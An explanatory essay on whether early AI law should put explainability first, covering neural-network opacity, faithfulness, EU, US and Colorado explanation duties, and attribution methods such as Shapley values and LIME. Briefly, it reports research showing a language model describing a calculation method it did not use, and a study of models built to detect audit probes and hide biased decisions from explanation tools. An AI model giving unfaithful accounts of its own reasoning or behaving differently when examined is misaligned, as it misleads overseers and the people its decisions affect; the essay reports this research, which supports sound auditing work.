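# Should early AI regulation put explainability first?

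## What explainability means and what the dispute is about

Explainability is the degree to which people can get a correct and understandable account of why an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced an output, such as a credit score, a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, or a page of text. Some of the first AI laws require organisations to explain certain decisions to the people they affect, and some writers want a similar duty for the most capable systems. Opponents argue that nobody can explain a neural network in full, that capable systems will explain themselves, or that explanation will lose its point once machines are more intelligent than people. Others think the inability to explain a system makes it dangerous.

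The dispute goes back to the way developers build these systems.

### Why a network's weights do not state reasons

Suppose a bank's programmer writes a rule into its lending software to refuse any applicant whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income. Anyone with access can read the rule, and it is the reason for any refusal made under it. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, contains no such written rule.

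A neural network consists of layers of many small calculating units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. In symbols, a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ outputs f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the w's are the weights, b is another adjustable number, and f is a fixed function, often one that turns negative totals into zero.

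A language model contains a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random. To train the model, developers give it text, compare its guess at the next word with the real one, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and then train the model further by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that pass a check for correctness. Each weight ends up with its value because that value helped reduce the error, and nobody records why it helped.

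Chris Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared neural networks with ordinary software. A programmer usually writes source code to meet a goal, and a machine turns that code into a file that runs. With a neural network, the developer goes straight from the goal to the finished file, without any source code. Olah remarked that the weights taken alone "don't say that much". In an image-recognition network, for example, researchers can't interpret a strong weight between two neurons until they have worked out that one neuron responds to a dog's head and the other to a dog's head joined to a neck. They can then understand the weight as part of how the network assembles the larger shape, by finding a head and looking for a neck beside it.

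Many neurons are hard to explain this way because they respond to several unrelated things. Olah hypothesizes that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Current models also have billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Olah considered the task very hard but possibly achievable, and compared it to working out the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, with no prior knowledge of it.

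### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

Transparency is the disclosure of facts about a system, such as its use, its data, its test results and its known limits. It may include no explanation of any decision. For example, some companies let anyone download the complete weights of their models, but users do not learn from this why a model gave a particular answer. Interpretability means both the study of a model's internal workings, such as Olah's dog-head neurons, and the degree to which people can understand them.

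A bank that uses a neural network to score loan applicants could publish its error rates and the sources of its data, yet leave a refused applicant with no idea what counted against her. Its researchers might also understand much of how the model works internally, but in terms that would mean nothing to her. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring as its example and argues that purely technical explanations do not give applicants knowledge they can act on. An account of a decision explains it to someone only if the account is correct and that person can understand it.

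The usage of "explainability" and "interpretability" is far from settled. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found that some authors distinguish the two while others treat them as synonyms. Of 15 people interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), ten took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, whatever the particular output. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, uses the terms in nearly the opposite way. There, explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system operates (the "how"), and interpretability concerns what an output means to its user (the "why"). If a lawmaker wrote "interpretable" into a statute in one sense and firms read it in the other, their duty would be quite different from the one intended, because explaining an output to a customer would take a sentence, while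 understanding the model's inner workings would take a research programme.

A duty to explain can also concern one decision or a whole model. The refused applicant wants to know about her own case. A supervisor who suspects that the bank's model marks down everyone from certain postcodes needs an account of how the model behaves across all applicants, because accurate explanations of individual decisions might never reveal the pattern. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) sorts the European Union's explanation duties partly by whom they address and by whether they concern an individual output. For compliance and forensic work, *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) sets a very strict standard, requiring explanations that give the true reason behind a system's decisions and cover the whole model. It urges extreme caution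 about using techniques that do not readily provide such explanations.

### Faithfulness

The true reason for an AI system's output is harder to get than one that sounds good. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other.

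A model's explanation of an answer can differ from how it produced that answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal workings of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. It found two parallel calculations, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit exactly, which combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. That method is valid and gives the right total, but the model had not used it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but developed its way of doing arithmetic separately in training. The account of two parallel calculations may itself be incomplete, because it relies on Anthropic's own tools, which the company says capture only a fraction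 of the computation even on short prompts.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful to that reasoning, they write, this may be the worst case. A judge given no explanation would at least know that one was missing.

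Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness to how the system works. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would come to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would not show how the system works. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

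Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that anyone will ever produce a strictly faithful explanation. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use or range of inputs. This makes it harder to draft laws. A statute that requires the exact reason may set a standard no firm can meet, but if it requires only a clear reason, a firm could comply by making one up.

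### What "early regulation" and "priority" mean

Early regulation means rules that lawmakers write while a technology and the science behind it are still immature. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) lists four features that often mark such technologies: little information at the start, continuing change, the possibility of extreme outcomes, and the possibility that people will react to the rule itself, for instance by getting around it. Explanation requirements seem vulnerable to this last problem, because it is easy to give a plausible explanation instead of a faithful one.

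Writers on technology policy call the underlying difficulty the Collingridge dilemma, which Shen (2026) applies to AI. While a technology is young, nobody can foresee its effects on society, and by the time the effects are visible, it is too entrenched to control easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which rules made on thin evidence may be useless or harmful, but waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. Major legislation typically takes years, during which the best AI systems keep improving from month to month.

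In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that when steam trains were new, the authorities feared that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the danger of exploding pressure vessels. Opponents of explanation duties would compare the worry about opaque AI to the worry about oxygen, while supporters would say that opacity is a real danger, as the pressure vessels were. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser do not conclude that lawmakers should wait, because waiting is also a decision and lawmakers can change a rule once they know more. But they concede that rules tend to persist in practice. A mistaken choice of what to put first could therefore last a long time.

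Putting explainability first means ranking it above other duties when regulators' time and firms' effort are limited, which is a much stronger position than thinking it valuable. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks to Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, from June 2023, Chuck Schumer listed explainability among the aims of his plan for AI legislation in the United States and called it "one of the most important and most difficult". IAPP's *Schumer outlines comprehensive US blueprint for AI regulation* quotes him calling it the "greatest challenge we have on AI". But in his launch speech he named encouraging innovation, not explainability, as the first issue to tackle.

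NIST's framework differs again, treating validity and reliability as the base for safety, security, privacy, fairness and explainability. A system is valid and reliable, roughly, if it does its intended job correctly and consistently. The framework also warns that organisations may have to trade one quality against another, such as predictive accuracy against interpretability, and that the right balance depends on the setting. A regulator that followed NIST could require banks to explain loan refusals and still spend the first part of its budget on checking whether their credit scores predict repayment.

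### The three claims

Much of the argument comes down to three claims, which people often run together.

- Early law should put explainability first. People need reasons before they can contest a decision, and regulators need to know how a system reaches its outputs before they can judge what else to require of it.
- Explanation will become irrelevant as systems exceed human intelligence. Either people will be unable to follow a correct account of what such a system did, or they will judge it by its results and have no use for the account.
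- A lack of explanation is itself a sign of risk. If nobody can say why a system behaves as it does, nobody can rule out that it will behave quite differently in a situation that no one has tested.

The two claims need different evidence. The claim about early law compares explainability with other uses of effort, so showing that explanations do good is not enough to support it. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* gives two reasons for a right to explanation: opaque procedures can hide mistakes, such as a college admitting applicants by gender or taste in music, and people need explanations to plan their lives. Neither reason shows that the right should outrank a duty to test the system for the same mistakes. The claim about superior intelligence is a forecast with two parts, and it is wrong if either part is wrong.

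The claim about risk has support from people who study these systems closely. Olah said he was very worried that unknown behaviours might suddenly appear in a network when nobody understands how it packs concepts together, and NIST observes that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair. Both are primarily describing a gap in people's knowledge, which may or may not be evidence that the system itself is dangerous.

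Someone can hold any one of the claims and reject the other two. A consumer lawyer may accept only the claim about early law. She may believe that a refused applicant has a right to reasons no matter who or what made the decision, so greater machine intelligence changes nothing, and she may have seen simple, fully legible scoring rules do more harm than opaque models. A safety engineer may accept only the claim that opacity is a warning. He may want the law to respond with testing, limits on use and delayed release, because faithful explanations cannot yet be produced on demand. He would expect the warning to grow more serious as systems become more capable, so he would reject the idea that explanation will stop mattering.

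A person can also accept the forecast on its own, expecting explanation to lose value as machines surpass their users. They may still think explanation is worth having today, though less urgent than accuracy or security, and see nothing sinister in opacity. Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, is near this position when he doubts that neural networks will ever be perfectly explainable and denies that this is a flaw. His doubt, however, is about whether full explanation is possible, not whether it would matter. A legislator could even accept the forecast and still want explanation duties now for systems that decide on loans, expecting a later parliament to repeal them.

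## What early laws require to be explained

The laws that now require explanations require them for decisions about people, such as a refused loan or a rejected job application. The duty to explain usually falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support the decision, and less often on the company that built the system. Some of these laws are older than modern AI and cover it only because they cover every automated decision, or every refusal of credit.

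| Law | Who must explain | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data | Anyone subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | On request, normally within a month |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | Anyone who considers that a decision based on a listed high-risk system harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | On request; the article sets no deadline |
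| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | An applicant whom the lender turns down | Within 30 days of a complete application, or on request if the lender first tells the applicant of the right to ask |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | The deployer | A person who gets an adverse outcome in areas such as work, housing, credit or insurance | Within 30 days of the decision, without a request |
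| California's rules on automated decisions, from 1 January 2027 | The business that uses the system | A consumer about whom the system made a significant decision without human involvement | On request |

It is harder to say how good the explanation has to be, and courts and agencies have given different answers.

### The Austrian phone contract

The leading European ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began with a phone contract worth 10 euros a month. A mobile operator turned down a customer, CK, because she was not creditworthy according to an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her the logic behind the assessment, and the company objected that the logic was a trade secret. It had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about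 her had equal weight in it. In October 2019 a federal court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the score was produced.

CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce that decision. The city refused, saying the company had met its obligation, although the company had told her nothing more since the decision. When she took the city to court, the judges saw clear signs that the company's information was false. It said CK had very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had found that she could not be relied on to pay 10 euros a month.

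CK could tell that something was wrong with this explanation, because a very good rating does not explain a refusal. If the company had given her a false explanation that fitted the refusal, she would have had little chance of noticing. The Viennese court therefore asked the EU's highest court how much a company must tell a person, and whether that must be enough for her to check that the explanation is true.

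Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the exception is a contract or consent, people can still demand that a human step in, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which is not binding by itself, and lawyers had argued for years about whether a right to an explanation existed.

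The Court held that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated mechanism works and the result it reached in their case. It reasoned that CK could not effectively exercise her Article 22 right to contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

It also gave some guidance on what counts as a sufficient explanation. The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because an ordinary person could not follow either. The controller need not disclose the full algorithm, but it cannot refuse to explain its system on the grounds that it is too complex.

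For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. A company might tell an applicant that she would have passed with two more years at the same address. It can learn this by rerunning the model with altered data, without knowing how the model works. The ruling is therefore much easier to comply with than "actually applied" might suggest. However, a counterfactual can be true and still leave out most of what went into the score. The Court left the national judges to decide whether one would be enough for CK.

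CK got less ability to check whether an explanation was true than the Viennese court had considered necessary. That court's expert had listed the minimum information she needed, including the formula, the value the company gave her on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted the company to list scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the information. The Court did not adopt the list. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets normally override the right of access. A person may therefore have to rely on an official to find out whether the explanation is faithful.

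The right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR has a large gap, because it applies only to the fully automated decisions covered by Article 22. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by holding that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A company therefore can't avoid the duty to explain by having an employee click "refuse" whenever the score is low. But if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the applicant has no right to learn how the scoring worked.

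### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, partly fills this gap. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a system's output, so it can apply even if a person made the final choice. The system's use must be listed as high-risk in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, but the article excludes systems that run critical infrastructure. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a fully automated refusal would normally fall under the GDPR instead.

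Article 86 requires the deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A bank could tell an applicant that her credit score counted most, that it fell below the bank's threshold and that her income did not make up for it. She would then know the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not why her score was low. It is not yet clear whether Article 86 also requires the deployer to explain that. A court that followed *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* might well say that it does, because she would otherwise have little to contest.

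On a plain reading, people have had the right in Article 86 since 2 August 2026, when the AI Act began to apply in general. This is not obvious, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 through a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. But Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, among the rules on market surveillance and remedies, and the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page gives no later date for it.

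A deployer could answer that the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk are in the high-risk chapter. If the postponement covers those rules too, no system is legally high-risk yet, and the right to an explanation does not yet apply to any system. Even if that argument fails, the right will be hard to use for now. Article 13 requires the company that built a high-risk system to give deployers the information they need to interpret its output, but that duty has been postponed. Until December 2027, an employer could owe a rejected applicant an explanation without having any right under the Act to get the necessary information from its supplier. The right is probably legally in force, but few people are likely to get much from it before then.

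### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain their rejections for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that turns down an applicant to state the specific, principal reasons. Citing the lender's internal standards, or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, is not enough.

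The standard requires specific reasons but little detail about them. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time, and it advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. The lender must tell her which factors counted against her, but not how much they counted or what would have changed the result. A lender could therefore comply without providing the counterfactual that the EU's court suggested for CK.

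A lender that uses a neural network may not itself know the principal reasons for its decisions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, addressed this in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which rejected the excuse that a lender's technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). The CFPB went further when it announced the circular, saying that lenders may not lawfully use a technology that leaves them unable to give the required reasons.

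On that reading, a lender may not use a model whose decisions it cannot explain, even if that model is more accurate than the alternatives. Few official readings of an existing law have come as close to putting explainability first. The reading required lenders to identify accurately the factors that led to a refusal, but not to understand a network completely.

The next year the bureau addressed a way of evading the duty. Regulation B includes a sample form on which lenders can tick common reasons, such as insufficient income. CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders with complex models could not rely on this checklist when none of its reasons was accurate. If a model marks someone down because of where she shops, ticking "insufficient income" gives her a plausible but false reason.

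The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025. This removed an official interpretation but did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific reasons. However, it made the consequence for opaque models less certain. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the bureau issued a new circular with much the same message on 5 May 2026. That claim is unconfirmed and comes from a trade column by the chief executive of a company that sells risk management tools to lenders.

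### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado extends a duty like the lender's to many other decisions. In 2024 it became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which would have required companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with SB 26-189, which covers automated tools used in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential public services.

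The new law requires much less. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026) report in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* that it drops the duty of care, the risk management programme and the annual impact assessments, in which companies would have had to check their systems for discrimination. It still requires a disclosure to people who receive an adverse decision and lets them request human review. Colorado thus comes close to putting explanation first, but mainly because it removed the other duties. Levi and Ghaemmaghami think the state was probably responding to pressure from industry and the federal government. Its choice is therefore weak evidence that explanation deserves priority.

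The statute itself also requires only a modest explanation. According to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the deployer must provide a plain-language description of the technology's role within 30 days. The 2024 law expressly required the principal reasons for a decision, but under the new law that requirement comes from the attorney general's rules.

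The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of those rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gives examples of explanations that would be enough. As in federal credit law, a company could not just cite its internal standards or policies. It could say that it refused an applicant because of her credit score and length of employment. If it relied on an inference, it would have to disclose the inference and the data behind it, for example that it inferred a job applicant's socioeconomic status from her work history and where she lived. It would also have to reveal any score it used. In one example, a landlord who charges a tenant double the usual deposit must tell him that he scored 82 out of 100 for the risk of property damage, based on his rental history and credit score.

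The tenant with the score of 82 could check whether the landlord had his rental history right, but he would not learn how that history produced the score. The draft partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to give deployers, as appropriate, instructions for identifying the primary factors behind an output. A developer may withhold trade secrets if it still supplies enough information to meet the law's requirements.

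National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes a revised draft from October that still requires notices to give the principal reasons and identify any factor that led to automatic disqualification. The draft also makes it hard to avoid this duty by keeping a person involved. If a manager sees a tool's score and her decision matches it, the rules presume that the tool materially influenced her decision, even if she also interviewed every candidate. The employer may try to prove otherwise.

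California chose almost the opposite threshold. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), its rules cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply to an employer whose managers understand the output, consider other information and have the authority to decide differently. People covered by the rules can ask how the system processed their information and what it produced, including its parameters, and many can opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human reviewer. California thus gives fairly detailed information to a small group, while Colorado gives a simpler notice to many more people.

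Colorado's Department of Law adopted final rules on 19 November 2026, as National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports. Lenders may use their federal credit notices to comply if those notices also meet the state's requirements. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a person who receives a poor explanation cannot sue under it. Penalties reach up to 20,000 dollars per violation, but until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation. Businesses still consider the burden too heavy and the start too soon. Crenshaw argued for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) that parts of the October draft went beyond the statute, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first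 obligations.

A lawsuit may delay enforcement. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to stop Colorado's 2024 law. *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026) reports that xAI argued the law violated free speech by forcing it to alter its model Grok and make certain disclosures, reached conduct outside Colorado, was too vague, and treated people unequally. The new law removed the discrimination duties at the centre of the case, and with them the basis for many of these claims. The objection to forced disclosure seems most likely to survive because the new law consists largely of disclosure requirements, although xAI originally aimed it at statements about bias. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until about 17 December, to file a motion challenging the new law. The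 attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on such a motion. The law can therefore take effect on 1 January 2027 but remain unenforceable for some time.

### Frontier models

Lawmakers have treated frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, differently. California's SB 53, from September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to have a safety framework and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

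A separate chapter of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and its duties began to apply in August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

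None of these laws gives anyone the right to know why a model produced a particular output. The closest provision is in an annex to the AI Act, which requires providers to document their main design choices, what they designed the model to optimise for and, where applicable, the relevance of its parameters. A provider can describe its training goals without being able to explain why the model gave a particular answer. In the terms used earlier, the frontier laws require transparency but not explainability. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not include explainability either. Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) describes it as calling for internal safety controls, dedicated safety teams, outside evaluation and oversight by company boards.

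The difference partly reflects the harms that lawmakers had in mind. A refused borrower has a specific complaint, and the lender can answer it with a few reasons. If a model might help someone make a weapon, there is no refused applicant who needs an explanation, and a regulator wants to know what the model can do and whether its safeguards work. The regulator might also want to know why the model behaves as it does, but no legislature has yet set a standard for such an explanation, and a list of three or four principal factors would hardly be enough.

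Many companies now build decision tools on frontier models, so both sets of laws can apply to the same system. The Colorado draft gives the example of a company that builds an application on another firm's language model and sells it to businesses. If customers will use the application in decisions about people, the company must obtain as much of the original developer's documentation as it can and pass it on. If an employer uses such a tool and it ranks a candidate too low for an interview, the October draft would require the employer to tell her the principal reasons. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires the laboratory that trained the underlying model to be able to supply those reasons.

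## How an explanation is drawn from a neural network, and how it can be wrong

A lender that must explain why its neural network rejected an applicant can change the applicant's details and see whether the decision changes, estimate how much each detail contributed to the decision, or examine the calculations inside the network. These methods can produce different explanations for the same rejection, even when the lender makes no mistakes.

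A bank's model deducts points for problems in an application. It deducts 20 points for high debt alone and 10 for a short job history alone, but 50 for both together, because people with both problems often failed to repay in the bank's past data. The bank refuses anyone who loses more than 25 points, so it turns down an applicant with both problems.

### Changing the inputs

To find a counterfactual explanation, the bank reruns its model on altered versions of her application and looks for the smallest change that reverses the refusal. In symbols, if f is the model and x is her data, the bank looks for the x′ with the smallest distance d(x, x′) for which f(x′) is an acceptance. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for the GDPR, to help people understand decisions, contest them or get a better result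 next time.

Without the debt, the applicant would have lost 10 points, and with a longer job history she would have lost 20. Both losses are below the limit, so either change would have got her the loan. The bank could truthfully tell her that it refused her because of the debt, or because of her job history. If it mentions only one of them, she may conclude that the other didn't hurt her application.

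To say which change is smaller, the bank has to decide how many euros of debt equal a year of employment. The model doesn't determine this, and a different choice can produce a different explanation. The bank also has to rule out counterfactuals that describe impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 15 years in the same job. A counterfactual shows how the model would score different inputs, but it doesn't predict what will happen if the applicant acts on it. If she pays off her debt with her savings, the bank will see lower savings when she applies again, and the model may lower her score for that.

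A true counterfactual can also hide discrimination. Suppose the model requires women to earn 5,000 euros more than men. The bank could correctly tell a woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned 5,000 euros more, but she would not learn that a man with her income would have got it. To find that out, someone would have to rerun her application with only the sex changed.

### Dividing the responsibility

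Feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a share of the responsibility for an output. The best-known way to calculate the shares comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a group's winnings among its players. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S. The second bracket is the difference that feature i makes when it joins the set. The first bracket weights these differences so that the result is an average over every order in which the features could arrive. With two features there are only two orders.

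| Order | Points lost through debt | Points lost through short job history |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 20 | 30 |
| Job history first | 40 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 20 |

The shares, 30 for debt and 20 for job history, correctly divide up the 50 points she lost, but they do not predict what a change would do. A longer job history alone would get her the loan. She would naturally read the shares as a guide to what to fix and conclude that it was not enough, because subtracting 20 from her loss of 50 leaves 30, which is still a refusal. The two problems together lower her score by 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley calculation splits those 20 points equally between the two problems, although removing either one removes all 20.

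In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the popular tool SHAP on Shapley values, and argued that only one attribution method has a certain set of desirable properties. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which still counts Shapley values among the most popular approaches to explainability, lists four such properties: the shares add up to the difference between this output and the average output; two features that contribute equally get equal shares; a feature that never affects the output gets zero; and if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two. No other attribution method has all four. These properties are a good reason to use Shapley values to divide up a score, but they do not show that a refused applicant needs her score divided up.

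The calculation also depends on how it handles features the model isn't given. A common method fills them in with values from other people's data and averages the model's outputs, which gives v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. Here x_S holds the applicant's own values for the features in S, and X_rest holds values drawn from a comparison group. The table above compares her with people who have neither problem. Suppose the bank compares her with first-time borrowers who have no debt but all have short job histories. Everyone in that group already loses 10 points, so debt gets the remaining 40 and job history gets zero. A notice of principal reasons based on these shares would leave out her job history, even though a longer history would still have reversed the refusal.

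Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as features are added. With 20 features there are more than a million sets to consider, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method for it. SHAP therefore approximates the values by assuming that the features are independent and that the model is linear, meaning that it only adds up their effects. But real applicants' debts and incomes are related, and the model in the example does more than add.

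SHAP's general-purpose version builds on an older tool, LIME. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple linear formula g to the results. It chooses the g that minimises

Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the altered copies x′, π(x′) gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω(g) penalises formulas that use many features. The weights in the formula then become the explanation. The applicant gets an accurate account of a simple formula that resembles the model near her case, and how well it explains her refusal depends on how close the resemblance is.

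### How the explanation tools failed

Researchers call the results of such tools post-hoc explanations because they explain, after the fact, a model that was not built to be understandable. Between 2018 and 2022, several groups tested the tools and found serious faults.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested tools that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. The researchers replaced the weights of trained image-recognition networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output end. This destroyed what the networks had learned, so a map that explained the original network should have changed greatly. The maps from two tools, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a network could only memorise them,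 and trained it to over 95 per cent accuracy on those images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit it was given.

The highlighted regions had looked sensible because they followed the outlines of objects. Adebayo and colleagues got strikingly similar pictures from an edge detector, a simple program that uses no information about the network or its training. Two other tools, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed both tests. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After much of the network had become random, a bird was still visible in its map, but the map no longer matched the original on which pixels counted for or against the answer. Someone judging by eye could easily have missed this change.

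*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that Guided Backpropagation's result on the test depends on the images. When the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, the tool highlighted the right object and passed. The test has nevertheless become a routine check on new models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, whose maps changed, as they should, when the weights became random. This only shows that the maps depend on the network, and they could still highlight the wrong parts of an image.

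The problem is harder when a company wants to mislead a regulator. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) imagined a firm with a biased model that must let customers and regulators query it. They noticed that the altered copies of applications used by LIME and SHAP often look unlike any real person's. To exploit this, they built a model with one part that detects whether an application looks real. The model makes the biased decision on applications that look real and decides on some harmless ground when they look like test copies.

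One experiment used a model that decided purely by gender and the records of 1,000 German loan applicants, a tenth of them kept for testing. Once the model was disguised, LIME ranked loan payments as a share of income as the most important feature for 91 per cent of the test applicants, and SHAP no longer ranked gender first for 85 per cent. The version built to fool LIME made the same decisions about real applicants as the original in every case, and the version built to fool SHAP did so in 80 per cent of cases. A similar model that predicted reoffending purely from race fooled LIME for every defendant in the test and SHAP for 84 per cent.

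The disguise worked only if the model could tell test copies from real people fairly well, and a disguise designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Using several tools therefore gives some protection, unless a firm designs its model to fool them all. Researchers were still proposing defences in *SHLIME* (2025). Slack and colleagues concluded that such tools are not enough to establish whether a model discriminates. But a much simpler check, comparing their model's decisions about real men and real women, would have shown that the decisions followed gender, always in the version built to fool LIME and mostly in the version built to fool SHAP.

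Using several explanation tools creates another problem, because they often disagree even when each works as intended. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work. Twenty-one said they had often seen different tools explain the same prediction differently. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

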